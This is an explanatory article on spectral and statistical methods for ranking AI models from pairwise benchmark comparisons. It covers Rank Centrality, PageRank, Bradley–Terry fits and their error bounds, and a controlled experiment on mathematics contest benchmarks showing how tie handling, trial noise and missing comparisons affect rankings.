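$$\frac{\lVert \pi - \tilde\pi \rVert}{\lVert \tilde\pi \rVert} \le \frac{C\, b^{5/2}\, \kappa}{\xi}\sqrt{\frac{\log L}{k\, d_{\max}}}$$

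The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squares, so the left side is a typical relative error. C is a constant of at least 8. The bound holds with probability at least $1 - 4L^{-C/8}$ if k is at least $4C^2 b^5 \kappa^2 \log L / (d_{\max}\xi^2)$.

The product $k\,d_{\max}$ measures the amount of data. It is the number of comparisons involving the model with the most opponents, and quadrupling it halves the error.

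The ratio b is the strength of the best model divided by that of the worst. Lopsided pairs are less informative because their results are almost certain in advance. The Rank Centrality paper treats b as a constant and suggests removing any model so strong that it always wins.

The ratio $\kappa$ is the largest number of opponents divided by the smallest. It equals 1 on a complete benchmark.

The spectral gap $\xi$ measures how well the graph connects the models. It is defined using a random walk that moves from each model to one of its opponents, all equally likely, regardless of who won. The gap is 1 minus the second-largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of the walk's transition matrix. It is close to 1 if the walk's position soon stops depending on where it started, and close to 0 if the walk tends to get stuck in one part of the graph. For 20 models that have all been compared with each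 other, the gap is 18/19, or about 0.95. If the models are instead split into two fully compared groups of ten, with only one compared pair between the groups, the gap falls to about 0.019. This drop alone makes the bound about 50 times larger, because all the information about how the two groups compare comes through that one pair.

The formula is useful mainly for showing how the error scales, because its constants are very loose. For 20 equally strong models with 2,400 comparisons per pair and C set to 8, the bound is a relative error of about 7%, guaranteed with only 80% probability. Selby's large-sample formula for equally strong players gives a standard error of about 0.9%. If the best model is four times as strong as the worst, the theorem applies only above about 46,000 comparisons per pair. Benchmark comparisons also share answers, so the effective amount of data is smaller than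 k implies.

For random graphs, in which each pair has the same chance of being compared, the error shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\log L/(kd)}$, where $d$ is the average number of opponents. Negahban and colleagues also prove that no method can do better than a constant times $1/\sqrt{kd}$ in the worst case, so Rank Centrality is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible rate.

#### Simulations against maximum likelihood

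Negahban and colleagues compared Rank Centrality with the usual maximum-likelihood fit of the Bradley–Terry model, using data simulated from that model. They drew random comparison graphs among 400 items, with the strongest item 10 times as strong as the weakest, and averaged the results over 20 runs. Their error measure counts wrongly ordered pairs, weighting each by the squared difference in strength.

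Rank Centrality and maximum likelihood had about the same error, which fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$, as the theory predicts. A further test compared errors in the scores with the Cramér–Rao bound, the smallest expected squared error that an unbiased estimator can have. The curves for the two methods and the bound were almost indistinguishable. Rank Centrality was also about ten times faster than the implementation of maximum likelihood used in the tests.

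The four walks MC1 to MC4 and ranking by the share of comparisons won did worse, and their errors stopped shrinking however many times each pair met. MC2 is undamped PageRank on win rates. It fails because, as the formula above shows, PageRank adds up one term per opponent, and in a random graph some items have more opponents than others. An item of strength 1.5 with 45 opponents of strength 1 gets 45 × 0.6 = 27, while an item of strength 1 with 60 such opponents gets 60 × 0.5 = 30. More comparisons per pair make both numbers more precise but leave them in the wrong order. A complete benchmark doesn't have this problem, because every model has the same number of opponents.

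### Finding the top K models

Someone choosing a model may need only the best few. A small average error doesn't guarantee finding them, since one badly wrong score can push a weak model into the top ten. The theory of top-K ranking therefore bounds the largest error in any one score. If that error is less than half the gap between the true strengths of the Kth and (K+1)th models, the ranking identifies the top K correctly.

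Jang, Kim and colleagues (2016), in *Top-K Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that any method needs at least on the order of $L \log L / \Delta_K^2$ comparisons to identify the top $K$ of $L$ models. Here $\Delta_K$ is the gap in strength between the models ranked $K$ and $K+1$, divided by the largest strength, so halving the gap quadruples this minimum. They also prove that Rank Centrality succeeds with this many comparisons if each model meets at least on the order of $\sqrt{L \log L}$ others. For 500 models that is about 56 opponents, ignoring constant factors, whereas a random graph needs only about $\log L$, or 6, opponents per model to be connected.

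Jang and colleagues simulated dense and sparse comparison graphs with 500 items, K = 10, a gap of 0.1 and 10,000 runs. They compared Rank Centrality with a two-stage method that starts from its scores and refines each one by maximum likelihood. When a quarter of all pairs had met, Rank Centrality matched the two-stage method and soon found the top ten every time. When only 2.5% of pairs had met, the two-stage method reached nearly 100% success, but Rank Centrality did not. The researchers speculated that spectral methods may be inadequate on sparse graphs.

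Chen, Fan and colleagues (2017) later proved in *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking* that, even when comparisons are sparse, each method alone needs the smallest possible order of comparisons, as long as the strength ratio stays fixed. This does not settle which method is better in practice, because "order" ignores constant factors. *Partial Recovery for Top-k Ranking* (2020) examines those factors and allows a few mistakes in the top K. The share of mistakes shrinks exponentially for both methods, but maximum likelihood achieves the best possible exponent and the spectral method does not.

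The equations that the two methods solve suggest a reason. When every pair has met equally often, maximum likelihood chooses strengths for which

$$\sum_{j \ne i}\left(p_{ij} - \frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j}\right) = 0$$

for every model i, so that the differences between observed and predicted win rates cancel out. Rearranging Rank Centrality's equation gives

$$\sum_{j \ne i}(s_i+s_j)\left(p_{ij} - \frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j}\right) = 0$$

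Rank Centrality uses the same differences but multiplies each by the sum of the two models' strengths. It therefore gives results between strong models more weight than maximum likelihood does. Maximum likelihood makes the best use of the data if the Bradley–Terry model is true. When all the models are equally strong, the multipliers are equal, and Selby shows that the score then has the same large-sample variance as the Bradley–Terry fit.

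### Uneven and adversarial comparisons

Random graphs in which every pair is equally likely to be compared are convenient for proofs, but most real data, such as chatbot votes or benchmark results with ties removed, doesn't fit that pattern. *Top-K ranking with a monotone adversary* (2024) studies semi-random graphs, which fall between random and arbitrary ones. An adversary sees a random graph and can add any pairs to it but can't remove any.

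More comparisons can weaken the guarantees. Lee, Makur and Singh (2026), in *Entrywise Error Bounds for Spectral Ranking with Semi-Random Adversaries*, point out that adding an edge to a graph can reduce its spectral gap. Extra comparisons within one group of models give the random walk more ways to stay inside that group. This can happen without an adversary, as in their example of a project that collects random comparisons and then adds items halfway through, which leaves the original items overrepresented.

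Lee and colleagues prove that ordinary Rank Centrality keeps its usual error bound for each score as long as the spectral gap stays above some constant and no model's comparisons are spread too unevenly. These conditions hold for graphs with a fixed number of blocks where pairs within a block are compared more often than pairs across blocks, but by at most a constant factor. For other graphs, they propose giving pairs weights between 0 and 1, chosen by an optimization program to restore good connectivity. The weighted method achieves the optimal rate if each model has at least on the order of $\sqrt{L}$ opponents.

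In one of their simulations, 30 to 135 items were split into three equal blocks. Each item in the first block was compared with every other item in the first and second blocks and with none in the third. All other pairs were compared with a low probability. With 135 items, that probability was about 7%, so an item in the first block had 89 opponents and one in the third had six or seven on average. As the number of items grew, the spectral gap of the ordinary method shrank toward zero, while weighting kept it roughly constant and reduced the error. On an ordinary sparse random graph, weighting made little difference.

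A newer proof makes the weights unnecessary. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs*, bound the largest error in any log-strength by a constant times

$$b\,\frac{(\log L)^{3/2}}{\sqrt{\lambda_D}}$$

for both methods. Here b is again the strength ratio, and $\lambda_D$ is the algebraic connectivity of the graph with each pair counted as often as it met. It is the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that has each model's total number of comparisons on the diagonal and minus the pair counts elsewhere. The result requires $\lambda_D$ to be at least a constant times $b^2 \log L$.

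Adding comparisons never lowers $\lambda_D$, though it can lower the spectral gap. For 20 models with 2,400 comparisons per pair, $\lambda_D$ is 20 × 2,400 = 48,000. Comparing one pair ten times as often leaves it at 48,000, so the extra comparisons don't change the bound. For the two groups of ten joined by a single pair, $\lambda_D$ is only about 406, which makes the bound about 11 times as large as when every pair is compared.

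The bound also holds if an adversary sees the first results before choosing which pairs to add. The method of proof adds a factor of $\log L$ compared with the best rate. Yang and Ma show that each small increase in the error threshold reduces the number of models whose errors exceed it by at least three quarters, so after about $\log L$ increases none remain.

The error may still get worse even though the bound cannot. The proof also uses a version of Rank Centrality that moves the walker in proportion to the number of wins, as Nguyen and Zhang's walk does. This version matches the original method only when all compared pairs meet equally often, so the proof does not cover Scorio's option of dropping ties, which uses win rates.

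The table below compares the results for random graphs, ignoring constant factors. In the last three rows, the probability that two models are compared may vary by pair.

| Result | Method | Opponents each model needs | Rate of the largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues | Rank Centrality, equal chances | $\sqrt{L\log L}$ | optimal |
| Chen and colleagues | Rank Centrality or regularized maximum likelihood, equal chances | $\log L$ | optimal |
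| Lee and colleagues | Rank Centrality, if the spectral gap holds up | $\log L$ | optimal |
| Lee and colleagues | Rank Centrality with weighted pairs | $\sqrt{L}$ | optimal |
| Yang and Ma | Rank Centrality on counts, or maximum likelihood | $\log L$ | optimal times $\log L$ |

### When the Bradley–Terry model is wrong

All these guarantees describe how quickly a method's estimates approach the true Bradley–Terry strengths, which exist only if the Bradley–Terry model is correct.

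The Bradley–Terry model is restrictive. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that a full table of win probabilities for n objects has n(n−1)/2 free parameters, while the model has n−1. For 20 AI models, that is 190 against 19. The model also implies strong stochastic transitivity: if i is at least even against j, and j is at least even against k, then i must beat k at least as often as i beats j and as j beats k. Rock–paper–scissors violates this condition, and results on a shared benchmark can too, even though they cannot form cycles.

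Hariri and colleagues built a small dataset in which a Bradley–Terry fit and accuracy disagree. Call the three models F, G and H:

| Number of questions | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | wrong | right | right |
| 3 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 3 | right | right | wrong |

F solves six of the eight questions, G five and H two. In decisive comparisons, F beats G 3–2 and H 6–2, and G beats H 3–0. Since F wins 60% of its decisive comparisons with G, and G wins all of its decisive comparisons with H, strong stochastic transitivity would require F to beat H every time, but F wins only 75%.

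To fit the model to the decisive results, fix H's strength at 1 and call the other two strengths f and g. Each model's expected number of wins must equal its actual number. F has nine wins and G has five:

$$9 = \frac{5f}{f+g} + \frac{8f}{f+1}, \qquad 5 = \frac{5g}{f+g} + \frac{3g}{g+1}$$

The second equation gives $f = 3g^2/(2g+5)$. Putting this into the first yields

$$2g^3 - 5g^2 - 16g - 15 = 0$$

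which has one positive solution, g ≈ 4.60, and therefore f ≈ 4.46. The fit ranks G above F, although F solved more questions and also won their direct comparison.

The fit's predictions explain the reversal. It predicts 2.46 wins for F over G, where F had 3, and 6.54 wins for F over H, where F had 6. These differences cancel, as the method requires. F's two losses to the weakest model lowered its score more than its narrow win over G raised it.

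Running Rank Centrality on the decisive win rates gives a different answer. The loss totals are 0.65 for F, 0.60 for G and 1.75 for H, and solving the equations gives:

| Method, ties dropped | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.750 | 0.625 | 0.250 |
| Bradley–Terry fit, as shares | 0.444 | 0.457 | 0.099 |
| Rank Centrality | 0.488 | 0.442 | 0.070 |
| Rank Centrality on counts | 0.474 | 0.421 | 0.105 |
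| Eigenvector centrality | 0.448 | 0.409 | 0.143 |
| PageRank, d = 0.85 | 0.436 | 0.372 | 0.193 |

Every method except the Bradley–Terry fit agrees with the accuracy ranking. Rank Centrality does so because its equation weights each result by the sum of the two models' scores, which is 0.93 for F and G but only 0.56 for F and H. The Bradley–Terry fit instead weights each result by the number of comparisons, five for F and G and eight for F and H.

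This does not make Rank Centrality the safer choice, because different weightings work better on the two datasets. In the running example, the Bradley–Terry fit still ranked the models in order of accuracy when ties were dropped, but Rank Centrality did not.

Collecting more data of the same kind would not remove the disagreement. Hariri and colleagues point out that repeating the eight questions a thousand times multiplies every win count by a thousand. The accuracies and the maximum-likelihood strengths stay the same. The disagreement also persists under random sampling. If each new question belongs to one of the three types with probabilities 2/8, 3/8 and 3/8, accuracy eventually ranks F first and the Bradley–Terry fit eventually ranks G first.

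Eight questions is also the minimum for such an example with three models and one trial per question. An exhaustive search found no strict disagreement with fewer than eight questions among datasets where all three accuracies differ and the fitted strengths are finite.

The two rankings disagree because accuracy depends only on how often each model is right, while the decisive results depend on which models are right on the same questions. A model can therefore do worse in decisive results without losing accuracy. If the Rasch model held, decisive results would follow the Bradley–Terry formula and the two rankings would agree in the long run, but here they do not. Counting each tie as half a win removes the conflict in this dataset, because a Bradley–Terry fit then depends on wins plus half the ties, which are 10.5 for F, 9 for G and 4.5 for H.

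The example also offers a way to check the Bradley–Terry assumption. If the model is true, maximum likelihood and Rank Centrality on counts approach the same strengths as data accumulate, so a persistent difference between them is evidence against the model. Hariri and colleagues conclude from their example that a claim about which method comes closer to the truth is meaningless until someone specifies the target ranking. They do not treat it as an argument against Bradley–Terry rankings.

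## What a controlled experiment on mathematics benchmarks found

Hariri and colleagues chose the accuracy ranking over all 80 trials as the correct ranking before comparing any methods. They then measured how closely each of 72 ranking methods matched it, first with all the data and then with a single trial per question. The 72 included PageRank, Scorio's "spectral" method and two versions of Rank Centrality.

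### Models, questions and trials

The 20 competitors come from 18 open-weight models, because OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b is included three times, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The models range from about 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, and most date from 2025.

The questions come from four olympiad-style contests with 30 questions each: the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examinations (AIME'24 and AIME'25), the February 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT'25) and the 2025 Brown University Math Olympiad (BrUMO'25). The researchers also pooled all four into one set of 120 questions.

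Every model answered every question 80 times, with the same sampling settings and the same 80 random seeds. Answers could be up to 32,768 tokens long. The experiment took 192,000 runs and 7,445 GPU-hours, so running every model on every question once takes about 93 GPU-hours. Each model also answered every question once by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word.

The reference ranking uses a Bayesian estimate of accuracy that adds one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to the 80 trials on each question. This turns an accuracy of p into (80p + 1)/82, which leaves the order of the models unchanged.

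### Settings of the graph methods

The experiment ran PageRank, the "spectral" method and Rank Centrality with Scorio's default settings, except that PageRank had a stricter stopping threshold, 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻⁶. It ran Rank Centrality twice, once with ties split and once with ties dropped. The Scorio documentation recommends smoothing when ties are dropped, to avoid disconnected graphs, but the experiment did not use it. The 72 methods did not include textbook eigenvector centrality, which has zeros on the diagonal.

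The rest include voting rules, rating systems such as Elo, Bradley–Terry fits and models from school testing. Many are variants of the same method, such as one voting rule with ties either split or dropped.

### Results with all 80 trials

PageRank, the "spectral" method and Rank Centrality with ties split ranked the models in the same order as accuracy did on all four benchmarks and on the pooled data, while Rank Centrality with ties dropped did not match that order in any of these five cases.

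| Data | Mean accuracy | Methods that match accuracy exactly | Methods with tau-b below 0.85 | Lowest tau-b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | 62% | 20 | 10 | 0.682 |
| AIME'25 | 53% | 19 | 7 | 0.771 |
| HMMT'25 | 33% | 34 | 7 | 0.758 |
| BrUMO'25 | 59% | 26 | 6 | 0.789 |
| Pooled | 52% | 22 | 5 | 0.748 |

The average method had a tau-b of 0.93 to 0.95 with the accuracy ranking, depending on the benchmark. With 20 models and no ties in either ranking, this means five to seven of the 190 pairs of models were in the opposite order.

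The researchers list every method that scored below 0.85, which corresponds to about 14 reversed pairs. No graph method is on that list, so Rank Centrality with ties dropped reversed at least one pair on each data set but probably no more than 14. Most of the methods listed are voting rules. Minimax had the lowest scores on AIME'24. It ranks each model by its worst defeat and ignores its other 18 records.

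Hariri and colleagues also computed each method's average agreement with the other 71. Their tables omit the middle rows, so only upper limits are known for some values.

| Method | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | HMMT'25 | BrUMO'25 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, PageRank, "spectral", Rank Centrality with ties split | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.950 | 0.954 | 0.962 |
| Rank Centrality, ties dropped | 0.935 | at most 0.916 | 0.942 | at most 0.932 | 0.955 |
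| Bradley–Terry, ties dropped | 0.940 | 0.916 | 0.950 | 0.938 | at most 0.950 |

Dropping ties therefore does little harm on these data. Rank Centrality loses less than 0.01 where the figures are known. The Bradley–Terry fit does slightly better than Rank Centrality on the separate benchmarks and slightly worse on the pooled data. It matches the accuracy ranking exactly only on HMMT'25.

This is milder than the earlier small examples might suggest, because with 2,400 comparisons per pair, a perfect record based on one result is very unlikely. Only the systematic effect of unequal tie rates remains.

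### How much of this had to happen

With ties split, Rank Centrality and the "spectral" method always rank models by accuracy, and PageRank has to with 20 models like these. The exact matches are therefore not evidence that the three methods are good, but the experiment confirms that the code's results are consistent with the algebra.

The same goes for much of the main result, that 19 to 34 methods recover the reference order exactly. The same 19 methods match it on all five data sets, and for at least a dozen of them the match follows from algebra. HodgeRank, for example, looks for scores whose differences best fit the observed margins between pairs. Its margin for a pair is wins minus losses, divided by all comparisons, which equals the accuracy gap. The accuracies therefore fit the margins with no error, and HodgeRank returns them.

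Another example is Nash averaging, which scores each model against the mixture of opponents that is hardest to beat. When margins are accuracy gaps, that mixture is the most accurate model. Each model's score is then one half minus half the amount by which its accuracy trails the leader's, so Nash averaging ranks the models in the same order as accuracy.

Hariri and colleagues support their choice of accuracy as the reference ranking by pointing out that it is also close to a consensus. It has the highest average agreement with the other methods on AIME'25, HMMT'25 and the pooled data, and is within 0.0005 of the highest on the other two. But at least 19 of the 71 other methods return the same ranking as accuracy each time, which raises its average agreement and weakens the argument. A different selection of methods could have produced a different consensus.

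Their other arguments are stronger. Accuracy estimates something a user can understand, the chance that a model solves a question drawn at random from the benchmark, and it makes no assumptions about how pairwise results arise. But an experiment that uses accuracy as the target penalizes a method for departing from it, whether for a good reason or through error, so it can't show that any method improves on accuracy.

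A fairer comparison would score each method on data that none of them has used, such as results on new questions. The experiment has no such test.

### The reference is itself an estimate

Eighty trials sounds like a lot, but some models are too close for it to separate. On AIME'25, five models in the middle of the table have these accuracies:

| Model | Accuracy | Standard deviation between trials | Standard error of the accuracy |
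|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.599 | 0.072 | 0.008 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 0.598 | 0.145 | 0.016 |
| OpenThinker2-32B | 0.595 | 0.060 | 0.007 |
| Light-R1-14B | 0.589 | 0.056 | 0.006 |
| FuseO1 | 0.585 | 0.064 | 0.007 |

The standard error is the standard deviation between trials divided by √80. A gap of 0.001 is two or three marks out of 2,400, so another 80 trials could easily put these five models in a different order. A method that "recovers the reference exactly" reproduces the order in this sample, including the parts that are due to chance. If a method reverses two of these five models, the results can't show that it is wrong.

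The low-effort gpt-oss model stands out because its accuracy over 30 questions ranged from 27% on its worst trial to 80% on its best. The standard deviation across trials is 0.145, but it could not exceed about 0.09 if the model's answers within a trial were independent. Its results on different questions must therefore rise and fall together from one trial to the next, though the cause isn't clear.

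### Results with one trial

Most published benchmark scores come from one run or a few. To see how this affects rankings, Hariri and colleagues ranked the models from a single trial per question, repeated this for each of the 80 trials, and averaged the results.

The researchers measured agreement with the reference as the tau-b between a method's single-trial ranking and the accuracy ranking from all 80 trials. They measured self-consistency as the tau-b between the same single-trial ranking and the method's own ranking from all 80 trials. In their poster, they describe choosing between these measures as a choice between fidelity and repeatability.

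A method can be highly self-consistent without being useful. Ranking the models alphabetically would score a perfect 1, because more data never changes the order. Self-consistency is still informative for a method one already has reason to trust, because it shows how much data the ranking needs to become stable.

These are the results on the pooled 120 questions, with standard deviations over the 80 draws:

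| Method, one trial | Agreement with the reference | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.8647 ± 0.0486 | 0.8647 ± 0.0486 |
| PageRank, "spectral", Rank Centrality with ties split | 0.8647 ± 0.0486 | 0.8647 ± 0.0486 |
| Rank Centrality, ties dropped | between 0.807 and 0.860 | between 0.807 and 0.862 |
| Rasch model, lower bound on ability | 0.8642 ± 0.0351 | 0.8831 ± 0.0370 |
| Nanson's voting rule | 0.8067 ± 0.0363 | 0.8925 ± 0.0497 |
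| Accuracy with the greedy run mixed in | 0.7856 ± 0.0309 | 0.8064 ± 0.0309 |

The graph methods again have the same values as accuracy to four decimal places, for the same reason as before. Their two columns are also equal because their full-data ranking is the reference. In all, 21 methods tie for the best agreement with the reference, and the next several trail by less than 0.005.

Nanson's rule, which repeatedly eliminates the models with below-average scores in a points-based vote, is the most self-consistent of all the methods but among the worst at matching accuracy. It settles quickly on an order that differs from the accuracy ranking, so the two measures need to be kept apart.

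A tau-b of 0.865 means that roughly 13 of the 190 pairs are in the wrong order, though this conversion is approximate because single-trial rankings contain ties. On a single benchmark of 30 questions, ranking by plain accuracy from one trial puts roughly 18 to 23 pairs in the wrong order. Its tau-b is 0.79 on HMMT'25. The reported differences between methods imply values of about 0.76 on AIME'24, 0.79 on AIME'25 and 0.81 on BrUMO'25.

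#### What more trials buy

One can estimate how quickly this improves. On AIME'25, a typical model's accuracy varies between trials with a standard deviation of 0.06. The gap between two such models then varies with a standard deviation of about 0.085. If the true gap is five points, a normal approximation gives these chances of getting the order wrong:

| Trials per question | Chance of the wrong order |
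|---|---|
| 1 | 28% |
| 4 | 12% |
| 16 | 1% |

Pooling four benchmarks of similar noise cuts the variation as much as running one of them four times, so the pooled ranking is more reliable after a single trial. For a fixed budget, adding new questions is generally better than repeating old ones, since it also makes the ranking depend less on which 30 questions were chosen.

#### Mixing in a greedy run

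Hariri and colleagues tried to improve the single-trial ranking by adding each model's greedy answers as prior evidence. This made rankings steadier on every benchmark, lowering the standard deviation of tau-b by 16% to 52%. It raised average agreement with the reference by 0.020 on AIME'24, 0.008 on AIME'25 and 0.049 on BrUMO'25, but lowered it by 0.022 on HMMT'25 and, as the table above shows, by 0.079 on the pooled data.

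The greedy run helps when greedy decoding and sampling rank the models similarly. The tau-b between the two rankings, measured with all 80 sampled trials, was highest on BrUMO'25 (0.768) and lowest on HMMT'25 (0.635). This pattern is plausible but not established, since there were only four benchmarks. The researchers suggest first checking on a small pilot sample whether the two rankings agree, and recommend plain accuracy if they don't.

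Switching between graph methods such as PageRank and Rank Centrality did not change the agreement when ties were split, but adding one run of a slightly different kind changed it by up to 0.08.

### Smaller pools of models

Because a result for 20 particular models might not hold for others, Hariri and colleagues repeated the single-trial test on random pools of 5, 10 and 15 models drawn from the 20. The table gives the average agreement with the reference for the best method on each data set and the standard deviation between pools.

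| Data | Best method | Average agreement | Spread, 5 models | Spread, 10 models | Spread, 15 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | accuracy plus greedy run | 0.77–0.78 | 0.209 | 0.107 | 0.057 |
| AIME'25 | accuracy plus greedy run | 0.80 | 0.144 | 0.071 | 0.038 |
| HMMT'25 | accuracy, tied with others | 0.79 | 0.114 | 0.059 | 0.033 |
| BrUMO'25 | accuracy plus greedy run | 0.85–0.86 | 0.136 | 0.062 | 0.032 |
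| Pooled | accuracy, tied with others | 0.86–0.87 | 0.084 | 0.042 | 0.023 |

On HMMT'25 and the pooled data, 29 or 30 methods tie for the best average. The researchers conclude that their recommendations are stable and that larger pools mainly add certainty.

The stable average tau is weaker evidence than it looks. Tau counts pairs of models, and a random pool is equally likely to contain any pair. If a method's order of two models doesn't depend on which others are present, as with accuracy, its expected tau is therefore the same for every pool size, apart from the effect of ties. The spread in tau is more informative. Five models form only ten pairs, so one reversed pair lowers tau by 0.2, and a small comparison based on a single trial can easily give a badly wrong ranking.

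The pools would be a real test for methods such as PageRank, where the order of two models depends on the others. The earlier guarantee against reversals allows a lead of 67 points over the mean with 20 models, but only 33 points with five.

The most lopsided pool of five on AIME'25 combines the two best models, at 0.804 and 0.729, with the three worst, at 0.236, 0.220 and 0.193. The best model is 37 points above the mean, which exceeds the limit. The more exact form of the guarantee, which checks both models of a pair, still holds, with 10.2 on the left-hand side against the required 10. PageRank would therefore keep the accuracy order in every pool of five on AIME'25 if it used all 80 trials, although the guarantee could fail for some pools with a single noisy trial.

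Rank Centrality with ties dropped is the other method for which pool size should matter, but the published pool results list only the best methods and so don't include it.

### The choice of benchmark matters more

For comparison with the differences between methods, the published accuracies also show how much the ranking changes when only the contest does. When the same 20 models are ranked by plain accuracy over all 80 trials, the AIME'25 and BrUMO'25 rankings have a tau-b of about 0.63, with 35 of the 190 pairs in opposite order.

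That is lower than 0.68, the lowest agreement between accuracy and any of the 72 methods on a single benchmark. The gpt-oss model accounts for many of the reversals. At high effort it ranks third on AIME'25 and eleventh on BrUMO'25, and at low effort it ranks eighth and seventeenth.

Trial noise explains little of this, because a model's measured accuracy over 80 trials is usually within a point or two of its true value. The contests suit different models. The low-effort gpt-oss model solves 60% of AIME'25 and 39% of BrUMO'25, while Light-R1 solves 59% and 69%. With ties split, rankings from all three methods also depend on the contest.

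The reference also has limits. Eighty trials show fairly precisely which model does best on these 30 questions, but they give almost no information about which would do best on another 30. All four benchmarks are contest mathematics with answers that a program can mark right or wrong, and Hariri and colleagues note that they did not test partial credit or open-ended answers. Coding or medical questions might produce very different tie patterns, and dropping ties might do more or less harm there.

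### Later version, new data and replications

The paper appeared in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics conference in July 2026, with the same headline numbers as the March preprint. In September, the Scorio project released several data sets of model answers. One of them, Scorio Trace, has 192,000 attempts, the same number as the experiment's runs, and should make the results much easier for others to check.

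No independent group seems to have published a replication so far. The closest is a smaller test in *Scorio.jl* by three of the same researchers, Hariri, Hinczewski and Chaudhary (2026). They used a Rasch-type model to generate artificial results for 11 systems on 500 tasks, so that they knew the true order, and deliberately gave two systems the same ability.

PageRank scored the same as plain accuracy throughout, with a tau-b of 0.979 against the true order after one trial and 0.991 after 32. A ranking without ties cannot score higher than 0.991, because the true ranking separates only 54 of the 55 pairs and √(54/55) is 0.991. After 32 trials, both methods therefore ordered every pair correctly except the deliberate tie, which no method recovered. Elo, which updates its ratings one comparison at a time and so depends on their order, reached only 0.661.

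The truth is known in this test, but it follows the Rasch model, another setting where no method can do much better than ranking by accuracy.

Newer data from the Scorio project cover 186 questions from five more recent contests, again with 80 trials each, but only four model configurations. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B comes first on all five, followed by gpt-oss-20b at high, medium and low effort. PageRank would give the same order, because the guarantee against reversals holds for these accuracies on every contest. The project publishes the accuracies but no comparison of ranking methods.

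The new data suggest where the original experiment may understate the harm of dropping ties. On AIME 2026, Qwen3.6 solves 92.2% of attempts and gpt-oss at high effort solves 87.6%. The two can differ on at most 7.8% + 12.4% = 20.2% of comparisons, so dropping ties multiplies their accuracy gap by about five or more. Low-effort gpt-oss solves 42.5%, so it and Qwen3.6 must differ on at least 49.7% of comparisons, and dropping ties at most about doubles their gap.

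These differences between pairs make Rank Centrality diverge from accuracy, and they grow as the strongest models approach a perfect score. None of the four original benchmarks had a mean accuracy above 62%, so the version that drops ties could do worse on an easier benchmark, or with stronger models, than it did here.

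## What happens when comparisons are missing, removed or added

The agreement between the three methods depends on complete comparisons. If some pairs of models were never compared, or were compared on different questions, accuracy no longer determines the ranking, and the top-ranked model can depend on how each method handles the gaps.

### Pairs that never met

Suppose there are two ten-question tests, one hard and one easy. Model P takes only the hard test, model R takes only the easy one, and model Q takes both.

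| Model | Hard test | Easy test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 of 10 | – | 60% |
| Q | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 65% |
| R | – | 7 of 10 | 70% |

P did better than Q on the hard test, and Q did better than R on the easy one, which suggests the order P, Q, R. Accuracy gives the opposite order, with R first because its questions were easy. The accuracy identity still holds within each test, so P's split-tie win rate over Q and Q's over R are both 0.6.

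P and R have no questions in common. A program can leave this pair out, as Scorio's Rank Centrality code does, or give it a win rate of 0.5, as Scorio's PageRank and "spectral" code does. The scores for each choice are:

| Method | Pair P–R | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Centrality | left out | 0.474 | 0.316 | 0.211 |
| Rank Centrality (or Scorio's "spectral") | 0.5 | 0.381 | 0.327 | 0.292 |
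| Eigenvector centrality | left out | 0.354 | 0.409 | 0.236 |
| Eigenvector centrality | 0.5 | 0.356 | 0.331 | 0.312 |
| PageRank, d = 0.85 | left out | 0.298 | 0.486 | 0.215 |
| PageRank, d = 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.344 | 0.331 | 0.325 |

When the P–R pair is left out, Rank Centrality makes P 1.5 times as strong as Q, and Q 1.5 times as strong as R. P is then 2.25 times as strong as R, which implies that P would win 69% of their comparisons. This estimate is inferred from their results against Q, so its accuracy depends on how well the Bradley–Terry assumption holds.

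With the pair left out, PageRank ranks Q first, although Q lost to P. Q has two opponents and the others have one each, so every link from P and R leads to Q. The random graphs in Negahban and colleagues' simulations caused the same problem. Eigenvector centrality also favors Q for having more opponents. Power iteration doesn't converge to the eigenvector scores here. Starting from equal shares, the scores of P, Q and R alternate between (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.405, 0.324, 0.270), so Q is first after an odd number of steps and P is first after an even number.

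Setting the missing win rate to 0.5 avoids both problems here, but it adds a result that was never observed. P's strength relative to R falls from 2.25 to 1.30 because the code now counts the 0.5 as evidence that the two are equal. This matters more when more pairs are missing. If a new model has met two of 19 others and beaten each of them 80% of the time, setting the other 17 pairs to 0.5 gives it an average win rate of 0.53, below that of an established model that wins 60% against everyone. In the Chatbot Arena data that Ameli and colleagues analyzed, 58% of the pairs had never met, so most of the table would be invented ties.

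#### Comparing everything with one reference model

To save money, some evaluators compare each new model only with a fixed reference model. Huang, Sun and Yang warn that the resulting ranking may depend heavily on the choice of reference.

PageRank is a particularly bad choice for such data. Every model except the reference has a single opponent, so each link from it leads to the reference. If every model has lost or tied at least once and the missing pairs are left out, the reference's score is

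$$\frac{(1-d)/L + d}{1+d}$$

With ten models and d = 0.85, the reference's PageRank score is 0.468. No other model can score more than 0.413, so PageRank ranks the reference first even if it is the weakest of the ten. Rank Centrality and a Bradley–Terry fit both give each model a strength equal to its odds of beating the reference, so sorting the models by win rate against the reference gives the same order.

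#### Graphs that fall apart

If no chain of comparisons links two groups of models, Scorio's Rank Centrality function stops with an error. Turning on smoothing removes the error but gives every missing pair a win rate of 0.5.

Because of its random jumps, PageRank returns scores even when some groups of models were never compared with each other, and it gives no warning. Let T be the total score of a group that has no comparisons with models outside it and contains a share g of all the models. With damping factor d, the group gets $(1-d)g$ from the jumps and keeps $dT$ from its own links, so T = g. If five strong models were never compared with five weak ones, each group would get exactly half of the total score, and the best weak model could easily outrank most of the strong ones.

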